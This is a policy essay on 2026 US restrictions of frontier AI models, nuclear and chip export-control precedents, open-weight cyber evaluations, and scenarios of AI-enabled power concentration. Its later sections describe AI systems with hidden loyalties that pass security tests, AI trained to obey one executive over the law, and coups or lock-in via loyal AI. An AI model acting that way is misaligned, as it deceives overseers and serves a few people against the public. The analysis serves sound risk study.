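G7 leaders met at Evian in France while the ban was in force. Some tried to negotiate a scheme that would give trusted countries access to the most capable models, but they reached no firm agreement. Chatham House expects such a scheme to deepen fears of a gap between the countries inside it and those outside. A middling ally would still be better off under such a scheme than under a list that one American official can rewrite overnight.

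RUSI accepts tiered access in principle, because there are good reasons to vet people before giving them a model with its safeguards off. Its concerns are who sets the tiers, what criteria they publish, and how people who are excluded can challenge the decision. In June the Commerce Secretary set the tiers without publishing any criteria, and those excluded could only lobby or sue. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which also lets European regulators demand access to a model, but sets out their powers in a public statute.

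The loss of access lasted eighteen days, too short to show what a lasting exclusion would do to a country's economy or defences, and allies could turn to other strong models throughout. But they learned how little notice they would get of a cutoff, and several began to talk about building more of their own technology.

### Testing rules that only some companies have read

Under the executive order of 2 June, a regular procedure was supposed to replace letters like Lutnick's. Officials finished the "voluntary framework" in early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a few others, but did not publish it. The executive order itself is public. Under it, the government may examine a model for up to thirty days before release, selected "trusted partners" may also get it early, and the director of the NSA decides which models are covered. Fortune's *Washington is keeping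 its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of partners.

Giving this job to the NSA is a little worrying after EternalBlue. The agency has experts who can judge a model's hacking skills, but it is also one of the organisations that would most like to use those skills. A model that finds thousands of flaws could give the NSA a month's worth before other defenders see any. No public evidence suggests that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

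There is a case for some secrecy, because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities worry the government, and developers could tune a model to pass it. That argument applies to the benchmarks and thresholds, which the executive order classifies. The order did not classify the framework as a whole, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, so officials chose to withhold the rest. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In June the administration had also reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national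 security push*, 2026).

Large developers gain from this arrangement because they know what the government will test for and can plan launches around it, while smaller companies have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework does not apply to open models, including Chinese ones. A consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The administration therefore has the most control over developers that already cooperate with it and hardly any over models that a hostile state could download.

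Senators and outside groups have tried to get the text. In August, senators wrote to six officials, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director, which suggests that they did not know who was in charge either (Office of Senator Schiff (2026)). On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for publication the same month. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026)). In early November it declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September (The Information's *Trump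 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

By December 2026 customers in most countries could buy the strongest models on public sale, including newer versions of Fable and OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has lighter safeguards, only to organisations it selects. It restored access for its American partners first, and at the end of June it was still asking the US government about its foreign partners. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework allows American developers to share an unreleased model with a foreign government at all. Allies therefore cannot tell whether they may test such a model before its release.

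## How shut-out states respond: India, China and America's allies

States that lose access to a technology often hedge by building the means to acquire it later without openly acquiring it now. This gives them a latent capability, meaning they have the plants, materials and trained people but have not made the finished product. After the June 2026 order, several American allies began to think about AI this way. The record of how hedging turns out is much longer for nuclear technology.

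Japan is the standard example. It has no nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection, but it can enrich uranium and owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Between eight and nine tonnes are in Japan, and the rest is in Britain and France, whose plants extracted it. Inspectors treat eight kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the stock in Japan would be enough for about a thousand. Japan says it will use the plutonium as reactor fuel, and plutonium from power stations is harder to make into a reliable bomb than military plutonium. But in 1969 a Foreign Ministry policy paper recommended that Japan go without nuclear weapons for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make them. Japan has stayed in that position for more than fifty years, under American protection.

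### What suppliers denied India

India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required it to renounce the bomb while China kept its own.

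Carl Robichaud, who manages grants on nuclear risk, describes in the magazine Asterisk how the suppliers responded. They drew up a "trigger list" of equipment that they would export only under inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation with India. In 1978 the United States passed a law that ended sales of reactor fuel to countries that kept any nuclear plant closed to inspectors, as India did.

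These measures mainly hurt India's electricity supply. Canadian engineers left behind a half-built power reactor in Rajasthan, which Indian engineers finished in 1981 and used as the model for their own designs. India's uranium ore is low-grade, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity for lack of fuel. The weapons programme needed far less uranium, since a bomb takes only a few kilograms of plutonium, and India already had a reactor that could make it.

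The rocket programme had a similar experience. India's space agency wanted a cryogenic engine to lift heavy communications satellites. These engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and get more push from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, but they are hard to build because hydrogen stays liquid only below about −253 °C. In 1991 the agency agreed to buy two engines from the Soviet Union, along with the knowledge of how to make them. The United States objected that the deal breached the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states to limit missile exports, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on both the buyer and the seller. Russia gave way in 1993 and sold India seven finished engines without the knowledge of how to make them.

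India began its own cryogenic project in 1994. The engine's first flight failed in 2010, and its second succeeded in January 2014. The delay had other causes besides American pressure. In 1994 police in Kerala arrested the project's head, Nambi Narayanan, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. The Russian engines also made a substitute less urgent.

The military case for blocking the sale was weak. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so crews must load it shortly before launch, which makes it a poor fuel for a missile that must always be ready. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel. India tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres in April 2012, almost two years before its cryogenic engine first worked in flight.

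### From the 1998 tests to the 2008 exemption

India nearly tested again in late 1995, but American satellites spotted the preparations and Washington talked the government out of it. In May 1998 a new government exploded five nuclear devices. It cited China's arsenal and Chinese help for Pakistan, but India also resented the treaty system. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made it permanent in 1995, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests had followed in 1996, so India faced growing pressure to give up testing for good. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later in 1998, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan responded with its own tests within three weeks. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries and lifted most of them by late 2001.

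In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at Washington's urging, exempted India from the group's main rule and let members sell India reactors and fuel. India agreed to put fourteen of its twenty-two power reactors under inspection and to continue its voluntary halt on nuclear testing. It kept its bombs and kept the other eight reactors closed to inspectors. India has still not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and now has roughly 180 warheads.

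Denial probably deprived India of decades of cheaper nuclear power and caused a good part of the twenty years it spent on the rocket engine. Its effect on the bomb is harder to judge. India waited twenty-four years between tests, and the episode of 1995 suggests that fear of sanctions was one reason. Once imposed, the sanctions changed very little. Denial also gave India a popular cause and engineers who could manage without foreign suppliers. But it still provided some leverage, since India accepted inspectors in 2008 to get foreign uranium. Other states that stayed outside the treaty could conclude that a large country can build the bomb and wait for the rules to change.

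### Why most capable states never built the bomb

India was unusual in developing nuclear weapons. Robichaud counts about a dozen countries that seriously considered or pursued them from the 1950s, beginning with Sweden, Canada and Australia. After India's 1974 test, the CIA named ten more that had the potential and the incentive to build them. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did so, and South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. About two dozen countries still have some latent capability.

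Many of the states that abstained had the technology, so denial alone does not explain this record. Robichaud argues that the large majority weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. Alliances made it less attractive, because a country under American or Soviet protection had less need of its own weapons and risked losing that protection if it built them. The United States used this threat in the 1970s to make South Korea abandon a weapons programme. Export controls, sanctions and the risk of attack also discouraged states from building weapons. Israel, for example, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks the norm against having nuclear weapons may have mattered even more, since most governments came to see little military or political value in them.

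Nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed. Supplier controls may have discouraged states that would have tried to build the bomb if it had been easy, and there would be little record of such states. But denial worked alongside a substitute for the bomb and a widespread belief that the bomb was not worth having. There is no such belief about frontier AI. A country's banks, hospitals and software companies could use a frontier model every day, while a stored warhead brings no day-to-day benefit. Countries would therefore give up far more by abstaining from AI than they did by abstaining from the bomb, and a norm against having AI would be much harder to establish.

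### China's ways round the chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. To comply, Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 that calculated as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Washington banned the H800 too a year later. Nvidia then offered the weaker H20. In 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell it, then reversed the decision, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes. Chinese companies' supply was therefore uncertain for several years but never completely cut off.

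China was subsidising its chip industry to become self-reliant well before the 2022 export controls, but the controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, a Shanghai company, manufactures them. SMIC has to use older equipment because the Netherlands bars the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chip-making machines to China. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses much more electricity.

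Smuggling has filled part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips. Smugglers typically buy through front companies in third countries and relabel the goods. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres abroad, which the United States did not restrict until November 2026.

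Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. The final run cost an estimated $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters but saves a great deal of computation by using only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. Its successor, R1, upset stock markets around the world in January 2025. American companies save computation too, so the controls may not be the reason for these savings. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a trend that began long before the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

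Chinese companies also learn from American models. The United States accuses them of "industrial-scale distillation", according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Distillation requires a leader to copy, so it can narrow a gap much more easily than close it.

Many of the resulting models are open-weight. Publishing weights suits a company with few chips, because customers run the model on their own hardware. After the United States restricted China's access to chips, Chinese companies released models that anyone in Brazil, Iran or the United States can download.

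### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, reported on its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. The other was the 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network. The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, and with the leading American models.

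| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the intrusion, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions in ten attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 was a clear advance among open-weight models, but it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the leading models achieved about half the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another model's answers might learn common skills more readily than rare and difficult ones, though the tests cannot confirm this.

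The simulated network had built-in weaknesses and no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers based Kimi K3's overall rating on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' ratings.

Testing the American models without their safeguards is a reasonable way to compare developers, but it overstates the gap a criminal would find. The publicly sold American models refuse or block much of this work, while Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. Anyone with the weights can train away the remaining safeguards.

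### How many months open-weight models trail

In separate tests, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind. An attempt at the network intrusion cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. UK AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

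The latest estimate of the lag in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the measured lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

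Raschka's earlier figures show no steady narrowing of the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Rankings also change quickly. One company's index ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same company's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). But Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to Ahmed (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

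All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released, so the true lead is longer than the public one. An index of many tests can also hide a large gap in one skill: Kimi K3 looked close to the leaders overall but failed every full exploit. The gap matters less for ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. The controls have therefore probably kept China some months behind at the frontier, but China and the users of its models still have commercially useful AI.

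### Allies after June 2026

Canada, Britain and the European Union had no frontier model of their own when they lost access to Fable and Mythos. What they should do depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts the possibilities by how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of open or cheap alternatives.

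| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If the leading state's models are only slightly ahead, other countries can use open models, and what matters most is how well and how quickly they put AI to use. If its models are far ahead, the leading state has something worth withholding. In the Chokepoint World scenario, a few American companies pull far ahead and learn to prevent distillation, which gives Washington the means and the motive to ration their best models. Winter-Levy and two co-authors advise countries to control something the United States needs, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. They argue that such leverage is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the worst one. Few countries have a company like ASML, however, and building one takes decades.

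By Raschka's measure, the world is still on the left of the table. That favours the advice in Leicht and Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026). They think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. This strategy relies on continued access to good models.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose several safeguards against losing that access. Important organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback, storing its weights domestically and practising the switch. Governments should also negotiate published criteria and advance notice for any future cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national data centre for running such models would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost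 under ten million. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, which many governments could afford.

Preparing to run frontier-class models without being able to train them is a relatively inexpensive hedge. A country that loses access to the current model can fall back on an older one. That is enough for most office work, but it may not be enough to defend a power grid against attackers with a better model. The fallback also depends on foreign governments. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. Neither could take back weights that a country had already stored, though these would become outdated.

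Most national programmes reduce dependence less than their names suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of "sovereign AI" projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The Emirates spent heavily and got a giant data-centre campus, but had to accept American export conditions and limits on working with China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes alignment with a superpower among its four recommended approaches. Alignment offers speed and the best technology, but leaves the junior partner exposed if the superpower changes its policy.

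Satellite navigation suggests that assurances from a friendly state will not stop others from building their own systems. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. China built BeiDou, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same duplication in AI. However, AI may be harder to duplicate, because Europe could afford Galileo and a navigation system, unlike a frontier model, does not need replacing every few months.

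### A joint project by middle-sized powers

Abecassis and colleagues want a group of such countries to train a frontier model together, in a project they compare to Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so ten countries can share an expense that none could bear alone. The main work would happen at a few central sites, and members would contribute money, chips, data or researchers in return for access. The managers would be free to act quickly under the members' supervision.

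The plan projects that the cost of a leading computer cluster will rise from $5.7 billion in 2026 to $20.6 billion in 2028. It values the European Union's existing commitments at more than €20 billion, roughly the price of one such cluster in 2028. These estimates may be too low. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted training runs of $5 to $10 billion by 2026, against about $1.1 billion in the plan, and a serious developer needs many experiments besides the final run. Anton Leicht, who had argued alongside Ball for adapting AI, has also argued for a joint frontier effort, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*). That is $125 billion a year, or around 0.6% of the combined economies of the G7 without the United States. These countries could find the money, but it would compete with spending on rearmament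 and pensions.

The most obvious obstacle is the project's need for American chips, which Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. Washington could delay a rival it disliked by holding up export licences, so the members would depend on America for hardware instead of models. They could use Dutch machines and Japanese materials as leverage, but only if the Dutch and Japanese governments were willing to risk a trade war for the project.

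Talent may be less of a problem, though the plan overstates how much of it is available. Its count of 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China includes people who left those countries years ago and now have well-paid jobs in California. Members would also have to agree on where to put the central sites and whose companies get the contracts, while competing with firms that release new models every few months. ITER, the international fusion reactor, is a discouraging precedent because shared decision-making among its partners has contributed to years of delay.

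Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a project that fell short would train researchers and give members more say in international negotiations. They also expect the project to spread the technology more widely than one state would, because members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold it. They consider this an advantage, though someone worried about proliferation would see it as a drawback and want to know who decides when a model is too dangerous to share.

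### When exclusion prevents, delays or backfires

Exclusion has prevented proliferation most reliably when the excluded states could get what they wanted another way. Japan and South Korea wanted security more than bombs, and the American alliance offered it. For a country without frontier AI, the equivalent would be reliable access. A Canadian government with a firm guarantee of access would have little reason to spend billions on a rival model, but the June order weakened confidence in such access. Keeping allies out of frontier development will probably require Washington to give up some of its freedom to cut them off.

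Denying technology to a determined state with good engineers mostly just delays it. The length of the delay depends on the hardest part to copy. India took about twenty years to develop a rocket engine. China still lacks the best chip-making machines, but its developers have stayed within months of the leaders because they could save computation, smuggle chips and learn from American models. A delay of a few months helps only if defenders use it. UK AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, but in 2017 many organisations had not installed the patch against EternalBlue 59 days after its release. Foreign defenders will be even less able to prepare if the same restrictions keep the best tools from them.

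Excluding a state is most likely to create developers outside any agreement when that state is large and the rules offer it only a permanently lower status. India went on to test nuclear weapons, and the supplier states eventually had to accept its arsenal to get inspectors into fourteen reactors. China is already further along in AI than India was in nuclear weapons in 1974, and the Chinese developer Moonshot has no obligation to show its models to American officials before publishing them. If an agreement left China out, its members would have to bargain with China later from a weaker position, and by then thousands of people abroad would have copies of Chinese models.

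## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders despite the chip controls. A lead that short would normally matter little, since the United States won few concessions even from its four-year atomic monopoly. But researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, think a gap of a few months could widen until nobody can close it if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Restricting frontier AI would then help decide who holds power permanently, not just who has the best models for a few years.

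### From AI research to factories

An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how it could spread from software to the rest of science and then to industry.

A lead might become permanent if an AI company automated its own research. Good researchers are scarce, but once a model can do their work, the company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. The copies look for better algorithms, which make the next generation of models more capable or cheaper to run, and that generation can continue the search without new chips.

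The loop could also slow down. Xerox's first successful office copier, launched in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's staff design the next copier, but copiers did not improve explosively. For AI to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only 50%, progress soon slows. Based on past gains in several kinds of software, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance of an accelerating loop.

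AI researchers could also work on other sciences. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the research capacity of all AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year. The same work took roughly a tenth of the computation each year, and the computing power available to run models grew 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. To see what this would do to technology, they use a standard economic model:

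g = α · S⁰·⁷⁵ · A⁻²·⁴

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is total research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. The exponent −2.4 is negative because people make the easy discoveries first.

For technology to advance ten times as fast as it does now, making a century of progress in a decade, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at once, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10, and then grow by 40% a year as the problems get harder. After ten years it would be about 620 times its starting level. Effort that grew 25-fold a year would reach that level in two years. In the paper's conservative case, where effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, it would take four.

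Research also needs laboratories, drug trials and other things that more thinking can't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which their conservative case still reaches in under six years. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The weak point is their allowance, a factor of about sixteen. It is a guess at how much physical work would hold research back, since nobody has seen an economy with almost unlimited thinking and ordinary laboratories.

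Industry would come last. Today, building more machines eventually stops raising output because people have to run them, but robots that could do skilled manual work would remove that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can each build a copy of themselves in two years. If three-quarters of the factories build copies and the rest make other goods, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. Some factories would make chips and power equipment, which would speed up AI again.

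Economic growth has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a common explanation is that more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can pay for more AI systems that do research, even without more human researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses "explosive" for growth about ten times as fast as today's, an acceleration comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

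### Why a small lead might grow

If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's proportional advantage never changes. If they start at 1 and 0.9 and both grow by 5% a year, the leader starts 11% ahead and is still 11% ahead a century later.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level already reached. A simple example is the equation dx/dt = x², in which a country that is twice as advanced grows at twice the percentage rate. Its solution is x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting level. The table shows the result for the same two countries.

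| Time | Leader (starts at 1) | Follower (starts at 0.9) | Leader's level divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12.1 |

The follower moves along the same curve as the leader and stays exactly 0.11 units of time behind, but the leader advances further and further in that time.

This equation is only an illustration. The leader's level becomes infinite at time 1, which is impossible, so the equation must fail before then as growth runs into limits on energy, materials or what better algorithms can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a gentler curve that never becomes infinite. On that curve, the leader's economy goes from about 20 times the size of the follower's to about 150 times in one unit of time.

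Limits on growth affect whether a lead can become permanent. Suppose growth stops at level 100 for everybody. The leader reaches that level at time 0.99 and the follower catches up at 1.10. If one unit of time is ten years, the leader has been far ahead for at most thirteen months. Compounding growth therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage, which becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the follower from reaching the same level.

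MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leader could do that without fighting by buying up scarce minerals and good sites for power stations before others see their value, building solar farms on the high seas or in space, or writing international rules in its favour. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether growth alone could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, without aggression or breaches of international norms.

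80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. To go from a quarter of the world economy to 90%, a country would have to outgrow the rest of the world 27-fold. If everyone else grew by 3% a year, that would take about seventeen years at 25% annual growth, or about five if the country's economy doubled every year. Trade would slow it further, since a country that buys and sells abroad makes its partners richer too. Other governments would have years to copy, bargain or interfere, unless growth became much faster than in either case.

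### What rulers have needed other people for

The government of a country far ahead of all others in AI might still answer to its citizens, as long as it needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to remove this check and seize power, even in an established democracy.

AI that is loyal to an institution's leader could help that leader seize power and keep it. Human officers have consciences, and many have sworn to uphold a constitution, but an automated force would have only the loyalties its developers gave it. A head of state could press for systems that put presidential orders above the law. Armed forces would probably be cautious about this, but they might rush for fear of falling behind a rival. After seizing power, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters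 with AI, and would then have no inner circle to keep satisfied.

Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. An AI system might pass every security test while secretly serving one person, and because developers build many systems from a few models, one compromised model could affect a whole AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI projects, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed a hidden loyalty.

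Restriction most directly affects the last risk factor, exclusive access. If only a few officials or executives can use AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons research, nobody else can match their plans or perhaps even detect them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share frontier systems with several parties and governments to buy critical systems from independent suppliers. Much of this is possible even if only a few states have frontier AI. A government could deny a model to foreigners and still give it to its own courts, legislature and auditors, though the June 2026 order and the secret testing framework show little sign of such sharing.

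The check could also weaken without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have served people largely because they could not function without them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described a similar path in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which elections continue and voters choose whoever promises the most material comfort, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This path is slower than a coup, so voters would have more chances to object. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would do so in time, because the companies that gain from automation could spend their profits on shaping policy and opinion.

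The final step would be lock-in, where a regime makes its power permanent. Autocracies have usually been vulnerable when the ruler dies or supporters lose faith. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI supporters could stay loyal indefinitely, and that a regime could copy its values into new systems as exactly as people copy a constitution or a scripture. The regime could also use surveillance to find dissenters early. But the technology that could keep AI supporters loyal could also be used to make a good agreement permanent, for instance if two countries verifiably built a treaty into their automated armed forces.

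*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* takes a more extreme view. It argues that whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition, so the default result is a global dictatorship whether a democracy or a totalitarian state builds it. This follows only if nobody else has a comparable system, which is the point in dispute.

### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

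The figure is based on the assumptions that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so AI does what its controllers intend. Someone who gave a 60% chance to both being true would put the risk at about 14% (0.6 × 23%), plus whatever risk remains if either fails. The second assumption also makes the figure hard to use when weighing abuse against accidents, because it rules out the worst accidents.

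Heads of government play a part in more than half of that 23%. In nonplus's estimate, the two likeliest routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

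An export control could reduce the danger from one of these two leading routes while increasing the danger from the other. Keeping chips and models away from an autocracy could help stop it from overtaking the democracies. But if the control also leaves frontier AI with one government and its favoured suppliers, it could make a dangerous alliance between a president and a company more likely.

nonplus admits that the ranges are wide and mix gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. There is no record of superintelligence to check them against, so an equally careful person could arrive at 5% or 50%. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because readers can argue with the reasons for it.

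### Whether a company could overpower its government

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra takes the danger from companies more seriously in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. At ordinary rates of progress, that gap is minor, and customers can easily switch between ChatGPT and Claude. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company that is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. As with the follower in the table, a company that stays a fixed time behind falls further behind in capability as progress accelerates.

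The police and the armed forces would then depend on that company, because they could protect themselves against its AI only by using the same AI. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the government would be relying on a workforce that answered to someone else. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and develop weapons that threatened the state. Cotra thinks this is plausible only if progress is fast.

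The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models within hours by sending a letter, which fits nonplus's view that governments can still stop a company. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and added that nationalisation would also concentrate power. But the government could do without Anthropic's models because it had other suppliers. A company with no close competitor would be in a much stronger position to refuse such a demand.

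Forethought's *AGI and World Government* leans, with little confidence, towards having a government lead the first AGI project, because company boards have never had to control political power and a chief executive with AGI might outwit them or win them over. A government-led project would guard against a company seizing power, but it would also give more capability to heads of government, who are involved in most of the risk nonplus describes.

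Cotra has considered keeping several companies level with each other, but she expects a tighter race to leave less time for preventing misalignment and doubts that anyone could arrange it precisely. She would prefer to require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outside inspectors would have to verify both. The rule on selling, at least as Cotra states it, conflicts with restriction because anyone could buy the models. Anthropic's policy of giving Mythos only to selected organisations would violate the rule, and so would the June order. A narrower rule that gave vetted outsiders access to the models might keep much of the benefit, but it would require someone to vet them.

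### Why rivals might catch up

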